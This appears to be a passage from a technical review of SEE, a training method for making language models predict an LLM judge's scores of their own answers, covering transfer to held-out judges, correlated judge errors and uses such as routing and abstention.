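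Judge biases in direct comparison may also contribute. Judges tend to prefer longer replies, and the win rate is not corrected for length. If distillation made answers longer, they could have won comparisons that their scores did not warrant. Judges also favor replies based on their position in the prompt, which *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calls by far the most discussed failure of pairwise judging. If GPT-5.4 had chosen by position in half of the comparisons, with the order randomized, a true win rate of 0.44 would have appeared as 0.47. The win rates are reported without answer lengths or a check for position bias.

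### Small gains in score, larger gains in comparisons

Scores and direct comparisons often conflict, even when the same model gives both. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23.32% of cases, including pairs with equal scores where the direct comparison picked a winner. The paper attributes the conflicts to coarse scales, which can give the same whole number to replies of different quality.

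SEE's answers may win more comparisons than expected from their scores because the scores are coarse. An answer that is better by less than a point may get the same score as the other answer but still win when the judge compares the two directly. Landesberg found that GPT-5's choices improved substantially when it was asked directly which of two replies was better. If so, SEE's answers may have improved by more than the 0.004 to 0.007 in the quality column.

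Random error in the scores is a less likely explanation. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five ratings of single replies differed from the rating the same judge gave most often. That much inconsistency makes a single score unreliable, but it should mostly average out over hundreds of requests, so it can't plausibly account for a fall of 0.096. Coarse scales can't plausibly account for it either, because they tend to hide differences.

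The win rates are subject to chance too. With 800 comparisons, the standard error would be about 0.018. SEE's 0.592 on AlpacaEval would then be about five standard errors above parity (0.5), while its 0.518 on Arena-Hard would be about one above, a gap that chance often produces. This standard error only accounts for variation in which requests are in the test, and a second training run could shift the results further.

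### Removing the mask or the balanced selection

Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions of SEE, each without one feature of distillation. One version computed the loss over every token of the response, and the other chose rollouts at random instead of spreading them across score ranges.

| Test set | SEE: quality | Agreement | No mask: quality | Agreement | Random selection: quality | Agreement |
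|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.707 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.705 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.575 | 0.609 | 0.507 | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| WildBench | 0.567 | 0.609 | 0.499 | 0.579 | 0.562 | 0.589 |

Without the mask, quality dropped below the untrained model's on the three public benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues justify the mask by arguing that training on every token would pull answers towards "whatever the judge happened to favor". The drop more likely came from SEE's selection, which deliberately includes answers with rare low scores, so training on every token teaches the model to reproduce some of its worst answers. Repeating the run with only high-scoring answers would show which explanation is right.

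Agreement fell as well, perhaps because the scores became a tiny part of the loss. In a response with a 300-token answer, the five digits would make up less than 2% of the tokens. The mask therefore seems worthwhile, but reinforcement learning does more to preserve answer quality. On all four sets, answers were better with reinforcement learning and no mask than with the mask and no reinforcement learning.

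Replacing balanced selection with random selection had smaller effects. Agreement fell by 0.009 to 0.024. The two full SEE runs differed by about as much, so the main evidence for balanced selection is that agreement fell on all four sets. Quality fell by 0.016 on HelpSteer2, even though selection only determines which score digits the model trains on. Either the choice of digits affected the answers indirectly or quality varies by that much from run to run.

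*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for training answers and predictions separately. If a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often correct, training it towards correct answers also raises its average confidence, while training it towards calibration lowers that confidence, so the two updates conflict. The paper's method gives the reasoning and the confidence statement separate rewards and applies each reward only to its own tokens.

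With Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of GRPO rewarded only for correctness and exceeded RLCR's by 4.3%. It also cut the untrained model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Damani and colleagues had found that RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, so the accuracy lost to a joint reward seems to vary by task. Ma and colleagues' results support combining a masked prediction phase with reinforcement learning. But because they rewarded the answers throughout, as SEE does, their results don't show what masked training alone does to answers.

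### The same training on Llama

Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering with Llama-3-8B-Base as with Qwen, although Llama's untrained answers were much worse. SEE came first in quality and agreement on all four sets, Adapted RLCR second and the untrained model last, even when judges not used in training scored the answers.

For Llama, however, better answers may explain much more of the rise in agreement. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge, SEE raised quality on HelpSteer2 from 0.529 to 0.752 and agreement from 0.527 to 0.684. If Llama's predictions had stayed the same and had always been too high, the better answers alone would have raised agreement to about 0.74. On WildBench, by the same calculation, better answers account for a little under half of the gain, so the predictions probably improved too. A distillation-only run would help separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues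 report one only for Qwen.

### Whether the predictions follow the judge's scores

If a model has learned more than the judge's typical scores, its predictions should rise and fall with the judge's scores.

Top-five accuracy, which measures how often the judge's digit is among the model's five most likely, is poor evidence that the model has learned to judge individual answers. SEE raised it by 5 to 11 points, to 88% on HelpSteer2, 91% on AlpacaEval, 75% on Arena-Hard and 74% on WildBench, while adapted RLCR's gains were all below 4 points. Zhang and colleagues call SEE's predictions "sharply placed", but distillation also teaches the model how often the judge uses each digit, and that alone could raise top-five accuracy.

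Results for the separate attributes have a similar weakness. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, SEE improved agreement on all five attributes, so the gain did not come only from complexity and verbosity. Agreement improved most on the attributes that the untrained model predicted worst, but correcting the typical score for each attribute would have much the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by plotting agreement against the judge's score. The untrained model's agreement was low at both extremes, while SEE's held up across the range. A model that always predicted 5 could not produce this result, because its agreement would be 1 when the judge gave a 5 but only 0.31 when the judge gave a 1 or a 9. A model that predicted a separate constant for each attribute could do somewhat better if the plot pools all five attributes, because a fixed low prediction for complexity would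 match many of the low scores. It would still miss badly whenever an answer got an unusually low score for helpfulness.

SEE's predictions therefore probably vary with the judge's scores, which fits the purpose of balanced selection. But the plot combines answers to different requests, so a model that could recognize hard requests but not rank its own answers to the same request might still produce a fairly level curve.

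## Whether predictions hold for judges not used in training

GPT-5.4 supplied the scores that SEE trains on and almost all the scores in the results so far, so a model that had only learned how GPT-5.4 scores would do well on those results. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the finished models with two held-out judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose scores play no part in training. They kept the responses the models had already written, had both judges score the answers on the same five attributes, and recalculated quality and agreement for each judge.

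The predictions stay the same for every judge. The model has no information about which judge will score its answer, so it can't predict lower scores for a stricter one. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test set | Judge | Quality: untrained | Quality: SEE | Agreement: untrained | Agreement: Adapted RLCR | Agreement: SEE | SEE's gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
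| HelpSteer2 | GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 0.704 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 | +0.099 |
| | Claude | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 | +0.085 |
| | Gemini | 0.682 | 0.718 | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.709 | +0.058 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-5.4 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 | +0.044 |
| | Claude | 0.637 | 0.660 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.704 | +0.095 |
| | Gemini | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.690 | +0.040 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-5.4 | 0.568 | 0.575 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 | +0.092 |
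| | Claude | 0.464 | 0.483 | 0.443 | 0.497 | 0.551 | +0.108 |
| | Gemini | 0.631 | 0.658 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.612 | +0.090 |
| WildBench | GPT-5.4 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 | +0.105 |
| | Claude | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.430 | 0.500 | 0.564 | +0.134 |
| | Gemini | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.620 | +0.096 |

In every row, SEE has the highest agreement and quality, Adapted RLCR comes second on both, and the untrained model comes last. The judges differ a good deal in strictness. Averaged over helpfulness, correctness and coherence, Claude gives the untrained model's WildBench answers 4.2 points, GPT-5.4 gives them 5.0 and Gemini gives them 5.7. Claude is also the strictest and Gemini the most lenient on the other three sets.

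### The same test with Llama

Llama-3-8B-Base, which had predicted GPT-5.4's scores no better than random digits on the two hardest sets, shows the same pattern of agreement after training.

| Test set | Claude: Adapted RLCR | Claude: SEE | Gemini: untrained | Gemini: Adapted RLCR | Gemini: SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.574 | 0.659 | 0.527 | 0.637 | 0.684 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.589 | 0.665 | 0.575 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
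| Arena-Hard | 0.384 | 0.502 | 0.362 | 0.411 | 0.559 |
| WildBench | 0.418 | 0.534 | 0.390 | 0.457 | 0.604 |

SEE's lead over Adapted RLCR is larger here than for Qwen on most sets. It reaches 0.12 with Claude and 0.15 with Gemini.

The only exception to the usual order was on Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, where Adapted RLCR had a slightly higher win rate (0.557) than SEE (0.552). The difference could easily be due to chance, and win rates measure the answers rather than the predictions, so this exception provides little evidence about transfer.

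Two models, two held-out judges, four test sets and two measures give 32 rankings, all in the same order. These results are far from independent, because both judges scored the same answers. Each model also went through each kind of training only once, so a lucky training run would improve the results with both judges.

### The case for a transferable skill

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SEE draws out "a transferable notion of quality". If the model had mainly learned the quirks of GPT-5.4, the training judge, its gain in agreement should shrink when another judge scores the answers. Averaged over the four sets, Qwen's gain is 0.085 with GPT-5.4, 0.106 with Claude and 0.071 with Gemini, so it is not consistently larger with GPT-5.4. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, the trained model's predictions are slightly closer to Gemini's scores than to GPT-5.4's.

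The model would be most likely to pick up GPT-5.4's quirks during distillation, which trains it on that judge's exact digits. Adapted RLCR has no distillation, so SEE's lead over it roughly measures what those digits contributed. For Qwen, the lead averages 0.054 with GPT-5.4, and almost all of it carries over to Claude (0.057) and Gemini (0.048).

The answers don't seem to be tailored to GPT-5.4 either, at least on the three public benchmarks. Quality scores from GPT-5.4 rose by only 0.004 to 0.007 on those benchmarks, while scores from Claude and Gemini rose by 0.015 to 0.027. On HelpSteer2, which also supplied the training requests, scores rose by 0.060 from GPT-5.4, 0.024 from Claude and 0.036 from Gemini, so part of that improvement may be specific to GPT-5.4's scoring preferences.

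This is good evidence that SEE's benefit doesn't depend on using GPT-5.4 as the judge. It is weaker evidence that the model has a notion of quality, because several simpler changes would also raise agreement with all three judges.

### Lowering every prediction

Untrained Qwen overrated its answers. It seems to have predicted 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence nearly every time, while the judges' average scores for those attributes ranged from 4.2 to 7.5 across the test sets. Training that only lowered the predictions would bring them closer to all three judges' scores.

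Suppose a judge gives scores of 3, 5 and 7 equally often on a single attribute. A model that always predicts 8 misses by 5, 3 and 1 points and has an average agreement of 0.477. A model that always predicts 5 misses by 2, 0 and 2 points, and its agreement is 0.737. Neither model can tell a good answer from a bad one. The same change in prediction helps more with a stricter judge and less with a lenient one:

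| Scores the judge gives equally often | Agreement when always predicting 8 | Agreement when always predicting 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0.342 | 0.675 | +0.333 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 0.477 | 0.737 | +0.259 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 0.638 | 0.675 | +0.037 |

On all three public benchmarks, SEE's gains are largest with Claude, the strictest judge, and smallest with Gemini, the most lenient. On HelpSteer2, the gain is largest with GPT-5.4. Across all twelve combinations of judge and test set, the gain in agreement has a correlation of −0.91 with the untrained model's quality score, so SEE tended to help most where the judge's scores were lowest. A real improvement in judgment could also produce this pattern, because the untrained model's errors were largest there and left the most to correct.

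The size of the gains also fits. Suppose training had lowered all three merit predictions by one point, and the judge never gave a score above the new prediction. The average error over the five attributes would then fall by 0.6 points. If we start from the untrained model's figures on WildBench and treat every answer as having the average error, agreement would rise by about 0.10 with GPT-5.4, 0.09 with Claude and 0.10 with Gemini. SEE's actual gains were 0.105, 0.134 and 0.096. Judges sometimes give 8s and 9s, so a one-point cut would raise agreement by less than this, but a slightly larger cut to helpfulness and correctness could make up the difference.

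Training probably did more than lower the model's predictions. SEE's agreement held up for answers with very low and very high scores, which would not have happened if the model had made the same lower guess for every answer. The model also can't have switched to predicting 5 for merit everywhere. Gemini's merit scores for the trained model's AlpacaEval answers average 7.6, so predicting 5 each time would have limited agreement to about 0.68 even with perfect predictions for complexity and verbosity, and the actual figure was 0.690. But Zhang and colleagues do not show how agreement varies with Claude's or Gemini's scores. The evidence that predictions follow individual answers therefore comes from the training judge, and the transfer results don't show whether predictions also follow individual answers for other judges.

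### What judges have in common

Claude and Gemini can share errors with GPT-5.4 even though they come from different companies. If all three judges had wrongly accepted the claim that an AK-47 is a bullpup, they would each have given the base model's wrong answer high scores, and its prediction of 8 for correctness would have looked accurate on all three.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if errors were random. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to nine wrong options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the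 same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different architectures.

The task in Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to what SEE's judges do. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings rather than the models. If a person rates one résumé oddly, every model that rates it sensibly appears to make the same error.

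Shared errors also affect which models score well. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the paper's measure of similarity corrects for accuracy:

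similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probabilities each model gives to the options.

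Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

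The paper concludes that choosing a judge from outside the group being tested isn't enough to avoid this bias. In SEE, training on GPT-5.4's scores may have made Qwen's answers more like those GPT-5.4 would write, in which case judges that resemble GPT-5.4 would also score them higher. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that today's leading judges may have more mistakes in common than the ones they tested.

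Two studies from 2026 express the overlap as a number of independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labeled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were in the same direction, with the judges giving the label "contradiction" to items that people had labeled otherwise. By the same formula, two held-out judges with this correlation would count as 1.4.

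*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence. Its ten judges, which chose between pairs of replies, were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The average correlation between errors was 0.24 for judges built on different models and 0.36 to 0.39 for two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed. Choosing a different model therefore reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

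Judges also differ in their biases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 prompts and compared the rating each model gave itself with the ratings it got from the others. GPT-4o underrated its own answers by 38%, while GLM-4-Flash overrated its own by 90%. Averaging over judges partly cancels opposite biases like these, but the researchers warn that it would not remove a preference most judges share, such as one for long answers. None of SEE's three judges scores its own answers, so the test leaves out self-preference as a source of disagreement.

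Error correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 seem too low for shared errors alone to explain SEE's results. If distillation had mainly taught the model to reproduce GPT-5.4's mistakes, much of its benefit should have disappeared when Claude and Gemini were the judges, and almost none did. But these correlations come from right-or-wrong verdicts by other models, and no one has published them for SEE's judges on a 0–9 scale. The judges may also share preferences that are not clearly errors, such as higher scores for numbered steps, and a model could learn to predict those from GPT-5.4 alone.

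### One scoring guide for all three judges

Judges that read the same instructions should score more alike. Zhang and colleagues print one judge's prompt and mention no other version for Claude or Gemini, so all three judges presumably used the same definitions, 0–9 scale and advice about complexity and verbosity. Qwen's own prompt defines the five attributes in nearly identical words. The test therefore changes the judge model but not the scoring instructions.

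The human-rated anchors in the judge's prompt could bring judges' scores even closer together. A judge shown a reply that humans rated 4 alongside the one it is scoring has less room to apply its own standard of strictness. The human ratings come from HelpSteer2, so the other three test sets presumably had no anchors. The averages suggest that the anchors had this effect. On the untrained model's answers, the strictest and most lenient judges' average quality scores differ by 0.11 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.17 to 0.19 on the other sets, though other differences between the sets could also explain the smaller gap.

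However, anchors can't explain all of the transfer. If they did, the held-out judges should reproduce GPT-5.4's gains best on HelpSteer2. Claude and Gemini both show smaller gains than GPT-5.4 there, and Claude shows larger gains than GPT-5.4 on the three sets that probably had no anchors.

The shared definitions are harder to rule out, and they matter most for complexity and verbosity. People could disagree about whether "complexity" means difficult vocabulary or difficult ideas, but the guide defines it as the intellectual depth needed to write the response. Even so, the judges seem to score these two attributes differently. The untrained model predicted 8s, and Gemini gave its AlpacaEval answers higher merit scores than GPT-5.4 did, so the model should have agreed more with Gemini. It agreed less with Gemini (0.650) than with GPT-5.4 (0.702). Gemini's complexity and verbosity scores were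 probably further from the model's predictions, though a wider spread in Gemini's merit scores would have a similar effect.

### Answers that are easier to predict

SEE changes the model's answers as well as its predictions, and an answer whose score is easier to predict for one judge will usually be easier to predict for other judges too.

Better answers are one example, because their scores move closer to the high scores the model was already predicting. For Qwen this effect is limited. If the old merit predictions had stayed the same and had always been too high, the rise in quality would have added about 0.02 to agreement with Claude on each test set, out of gains of 0.085 to 0.134. It would have added 0.014 to 0.035 to agreement with Gemini, which is about 15% of the gain on WildBench but 60% on HelpSteer2.

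Llama's answers improved much more, and on HelpSteer2 better answers could explain the entire gain in agreement with Gemini. Arena-Hard is more informative because answer quality rose by only 0.046 there, while agreement with Gemini rose by 0.197. By the same calculation, better answers account for about 0.03 of that gain, so most of it must have come from something else.

Agreement could also rise if answers became more uniform without becoming better. Suppose a model misses each of the three merit scores by two points. For complexity and verbosity, the judge gives 2, 4 and 6 equally often and the model always predicts 4, so it misses by 1.3 points on average. Agreement is then about 0.65. If the model starts writing every answer at the same length and level, so that both scores are always 4, agreement rises to about 0.75. This gain of 0.10 is as large as most of SEE's, even though the model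 has learned nothing about how to evaluate an answer. Any judge that scored the uniform style consistently would show a similar gain.

Uniform answers can't be the only cause, since SEE's agreement with GPT-5.4 improved on all five attributes on Arena-Hard and WildBench. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the judges' scores vary before and after training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

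### A second judge and a reversed rubric

Ashley and colleagues, whose models predict a grade before answering, repeated their experiments with GPT OSS 120B as the judge instead of Llama 3.3 70B. MobileLLM-R1 replaced GPT OSS 120B among the models tested. GPT OSS 120B was a harsher judge, but report cards still generally improved the predictions. Ashley and colleagues say this confirms that their findings "generalize across evaluators".

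The method generalized to a new judge, GPT OSS 120B, but the experiment doesn't test whether predictions transfer from one judge to another. Repeating the experiment with GPT OSS 120B meant making new report cards from its grades, so the models had information about this judge before they predicted its grades. In SEE's test, the models had no information about Claude or Gemini.

The second judge also made the task easier in one respect. Ashley and colleagues found GPT OSS 120B less suitable as a judge because it tended to give many responses the same grade and sometimes produced corrupted output. The more often a judge gives the same grade, the more often a model can be right by copying its report card.

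Ashley and colleagues could have tested transfer with the same materials by comparing the predictions of the small models they had fine-tuned on Llama 3.3 70B's grades with GPT OSS 120B's grades for the same answers. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's most common grade for medical questions was "great". If a harsher judge graded most of those answers "bad", a model that had only learned to predict "great" for medical questions would be wrong about most of them, while one that could identify its weaker answers would still rank them correctly.

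The reversed rubric, which rewards bad answers, seems like a stricter test because it changes which answers the judge scores highly. Most models still beat chance on most datasets, though they predicted less well than under the normal rubric. But the prediction prompts don't describe the rubric, so a model could learn of the reversal only from its report card. A model that missed the reversal and relied on its own estimate of which questions are easy would tend to predict "great" for the answers that the judge marked down.

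The rubric also makes one grade far more likely than the others. Ashley and colleagues reversed the standards for each criterion but kept the rule that a "bad" on any one criterion makes the whole grade "bad". Clear writing now counts as "bad" for coherence, so an answer that is completely wrong but clearly written should still get a "bad". Only an answer that failed all six criteria by the original standards could be "great". If the judge followed these instructions, nearly every ordinary answer would have received a "bad", and a model could beat random guessing without understanding anything about itself or the question.

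### Tests that would separate the explanations

Testing both models on the same answers would remove the effect of SEE's changes to the writing. Zhang and colleagues could collect several answers to each request, half from the untrained model and half from the trained one, and have both models predict scores for all of them. If the trained model predicts scores for the untrained model's answers more accurately than the untrained model does, its predictions have improved. If both models predict scores more accurately for the trained model's answers than for the untrained model's, training has made the answers easier to score.

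The comparison should use rank correlation, which a model can't improve by lowering every prediction by the same amount. The correlation should be calculated among answers to the same request, so that a model gets no credit for recognizing hard requests. If training only on GPT-5.4's scores raised the rank correlation with Claude's and Gemini's scores, that would be the clearest evidence that the ability to tell answers apart had transferred.

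The agreement score requires a separate constant predictor for each judge. For the strict judge in the example, who gives 2, 4 and 6 equally often, the best constant is 4, with an agreement of 0.737. A model that had learned from a more lenient training judge to always predict 5 would get 0.675. Agreement above 0.675 would show that more than the training judge's typical score had carried over, and agreement above 0.737 would be higher than knowing only the new judge's typical score allows.

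On HelpSteer2, SEE's agreement is 0.670 with Claude and 0.709 with Gemini. A predictor that always gives the same score would reach an estimated 0.70 agreement with the human ratings in that dataset. Without knowing how much Claude's and Gemini's own scores vary, one can't tell whether SEE beats such a predictor for either judge.

Agreement between the judges themselves would show how much transfer is possible. If a second judge scored every attribute one point lower than GPT-5.4, a model that predicted GPT-5.4 perfectly would have an agreement of only 0.79 with the second judge, even though the two judges would rank all answers identically. On AlpacaEval, GPT-5.4's merit scores for SEE's answers average 1.2 points higher than Claude's. That difference alone would limit a model that predicted GPT-5.4 perfectly to an agreement of about 0.85 with Claude, and disagreements over individual answers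 would lower the limit further. SEE's 0.704 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues have all three judges' scores for the same answers, so they could calculate this limit without calling a judge again. A trained model could even exceed it, because GPT-5.4's score for a particular answer includes some random error, and a model that learns from thousands of scores averages much of that error out. If the model agreed with Claude more closely than GPT-5.4 does, it would probably have learned something the judges have in common.

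Another comparison would be with a second model trained on Claude's scores. If the model trained on GPT-5.4's scores predicted Claude's scores nearly as well, little of what a model learns from SEE would be specific to one judge. This is a demanding test, because the second model would also have learned how strict Claude is.

All of these tests use the same scoring guide. A test of a different guide would need a judge with different criteria, such as whether a reply is suitable for a ten-year-old or whether it admits what it doesn't know. Some answers that GPT-5.4 rates highly would then deserve low scores. A model that had learned one general standard would still predict high scores for them, so its rank correlation with the new judge would be limited by how much the two sets of criteria overlap. If the model's prompt included the new criteria and its predictions changed to match them, the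 model would have learned to apply a scoring guide, not only to predict the scores that one usually produces.

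## Using predicted scores when no judge is present

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could use its own predicted scores, without calling a judge, to choose the best of several drafts, decline to answer, or pass a hard request to a stronger model. They don't test a system that does any of these. Ashley and colleagues also leave complete routing systems to future work.

Choosing among drafts requires predicted scores that rank drafts of the same request correctly, but it doesn't matter if the scores are all too high or too low by the same amount. Deciding when to decline a request or pass it on requires scores that distinguish between requests, and a threshold that accounts for whether the scores run high or low. A model that only recognizes hard requests could make both of these decisions well and still be useless for choosing among its drafts.

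### Choosing among several answers

Damani and colleagues tested this use on questions with known answers. Their RLCR model, trained on HotpotQA to state accurately how likely its answers are to be correct, wrote several answers to each question. They compared three ways to choose among them: the most common answer, the answer with the highest stated confidence, and a vote weighted by confidence. If two responses give 1912 with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and three give 1921 with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then 1921 wins a plain vote, but 1912 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.0.

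The weighted vote was the most accurate on average over seven datasets. It also beat two methods that used the probability the model assigned to its own text instead of its stated confidence. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't tabulate them. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence probably did worse because it relies on a single number, which often belongs to an answer the model has overrated.

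Voting, the method that performed best, doesn't work for open-ended requests. No two drafts of a wedding speech are the same, so there are no matching answers to count, and a model trained with SEE would have to choose the draft with the highest predicted score.

A related test shows that RLCR's confidence depends on the answer as well as the question. The model's confidence varied more across 16 separate solutions to a question than across 16 analyses of one solution. However, on unfamiliar datasets its average confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

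Yang and colleagues also weighted votes, using LaSeR's self-score, which they derived from the probability of one special token after the solution. The weighted vote did better than a plain one on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, but they too show this result only as a graph. The best numerical comparison for choosing a single answer is Tan and colleagues' model, which gained 4.3 to 8.6 percentage points in mathematics.

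Predicted scores have also helped choose among open-ended answers, though a separate model predicted them. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, trained 13-billion-parameter scorers on 30,000 requests each. Each training score combined a model's rating of its own reply, made with a reference answer in view, with the reply's similarity to that reference. One scorer then picked the best of 32 replies by WizardLM-13B to each AlpacaEval request. This raised the win rate from 89.17% to 92.48% against an older OpenAI model, and from 12.03% to 15.90% against GPT-4 Turbo.

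The scorer had learned from replies by a different model, Vicuna-13B, so its skill carried over from one model's writing to another's. This result makes SEE's proposal more plausible, but a model that scores its own drafts may miss its own errors.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer by withholding any answer whose predicted score falls below a threshold. LaSeR's threshold is 0.5, halfway between the verifier's verdicts of 0 for a wrong solution and 1 for a correct one. The table shows how well this rule separated correct solutions from wrong ones on competition-style mathematics. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones. Flipping a coin would score 50, and accepting everything would score 0.

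| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning, asked to check its own solutions | LaSeR self-score | Separate 7B verifier | Separate 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

Two separate verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, scored the LaSeR models' solutions. The two 7B models' self-scores were about as good as the scores from a verifier ten times their size.

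Even with an average near 80, a self-score can reject many correct solutions. On the AIME 2024 competition, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solved 19.1% of problems after LaSeR training, and its self-score classified 87.2% of solutions correctly. But the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions was 64.6, which implies that it rejected nearly all the wrong solutions and about half of the correct ones. A product that used this threshold to decide which answers to show would withhold those correct solutions too.

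The scores were also less reliable outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general reasoning questions, the harmonic mean during training stayed between 65 and 70. They suspect this was because the model was weaker on these questions and the small model supplying the verdicts made too many mistakes. Scores from a judge of open-ended answers may be similarly noisy.

Ye and Ng tested a system that declines to answer open-ended requests when its reply has a low predicted score. Across 850 requests with one reply each, their scorers' predictions had an average correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4's ratings. When the answering models rated their own replies without training or a reference answer, the correlation was 0.11. Another method that needs no training reached 0.41 by writing three more replies to the same request and measuring how closely they resemble the first.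 As the system declined more of the replies with low predicted scores, GPT-4's average rating of the remaining ones rose.

A system can also revise an answer that gets a low score, but the gains from revision were small. When WizardLM-13B revised all its replies, their average rating rose from 6.69 to 6.85 out of 10.

Poor calibration is easier to work around here than poor discrimination. Damani and colleagues also measured confidence by the average probability that the RLVR model assigned to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but a calibration error of 0.36. A rule such as "answer only when at least 70% sure" would fail because nearly every answer would pass, but a developer could find a better threshold by checking a sample of answers. No threshold would work for the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the penalty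 on only its analysis and confidence. That model was much better calibrated, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Developers can instead train a model to decline directly. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so the model gains by answering only when its chance of being correct is above 50%. These rewards fix the threshold during training, whereas a developer can change the threshold on a predicted score at any time.

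### Passing questions to a stronger model

In an invented example of routing, a small model answers 100 questions at 1 cent each. A judge would give 60 of its answers an 8 and the other 40 a 3, for an average of 6. A stronger model costs 9 cents per question and would always score 8. The developer values each extra point at 3 cents, so calling the stronger model is worth the cost only if it adds at least three points. The small model should therefore hand a question to the stronger model whenever it expects its own answer to score below 5.

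| Small model's predictions | Threshold | Questions passed on | Weak answers left | Average score | Total cost | Net gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every time | 5 | 0 | 40 | 6.0 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 6 every time | 7 | 100 | 0 | 8.0 | $10.00 | −$3.00 |
| 3 or 8, unrelated to the answer | 5 | 40 | 24 | 6.8 | $4.60 | −$1.20 |
| 3 or 8, usually correct | 5 | 40 | 8 | 7.6 | $4.60 | +$1.20 |
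| 6 or 9, always in the right order | 5 | 0 | 40 | 6.0 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 6 or 9, always in the right order | 7 | 40 | 0 | 8.0 | $4.60 | +$2.40 |

The predictions in the first four rows are exactly right on average, but only those in the fourth row make money. A model that always predicts 6 can only keep every question or hand off every question. A model whose predictions of 3 and 8 are unrelated to the quality of its answers does worse than no routing, because it sends 24 good answers to be replaced at 9 cents each. The "usually correct" model hands off the same number of questions at the same cost, but it would have answered 32 of them badly.

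In the last two rows, the model ranks its answers perfectly but overrates them. It gains nothing with a threshold of 5 but achieves the largest possible gain with a threshold of 7. A developer could find the better threshold by having a judge score a sample of answers once, before release.

A threshold chosen using one judge may not suit another, even if the predictions transfer. Because Claude is stricter than GPT-5.4, a threshold chosen using GPT-5.4 would let through some answers that Claude would score below that threshold. The choice among drafts would not change, because it doesn't use a threshold.

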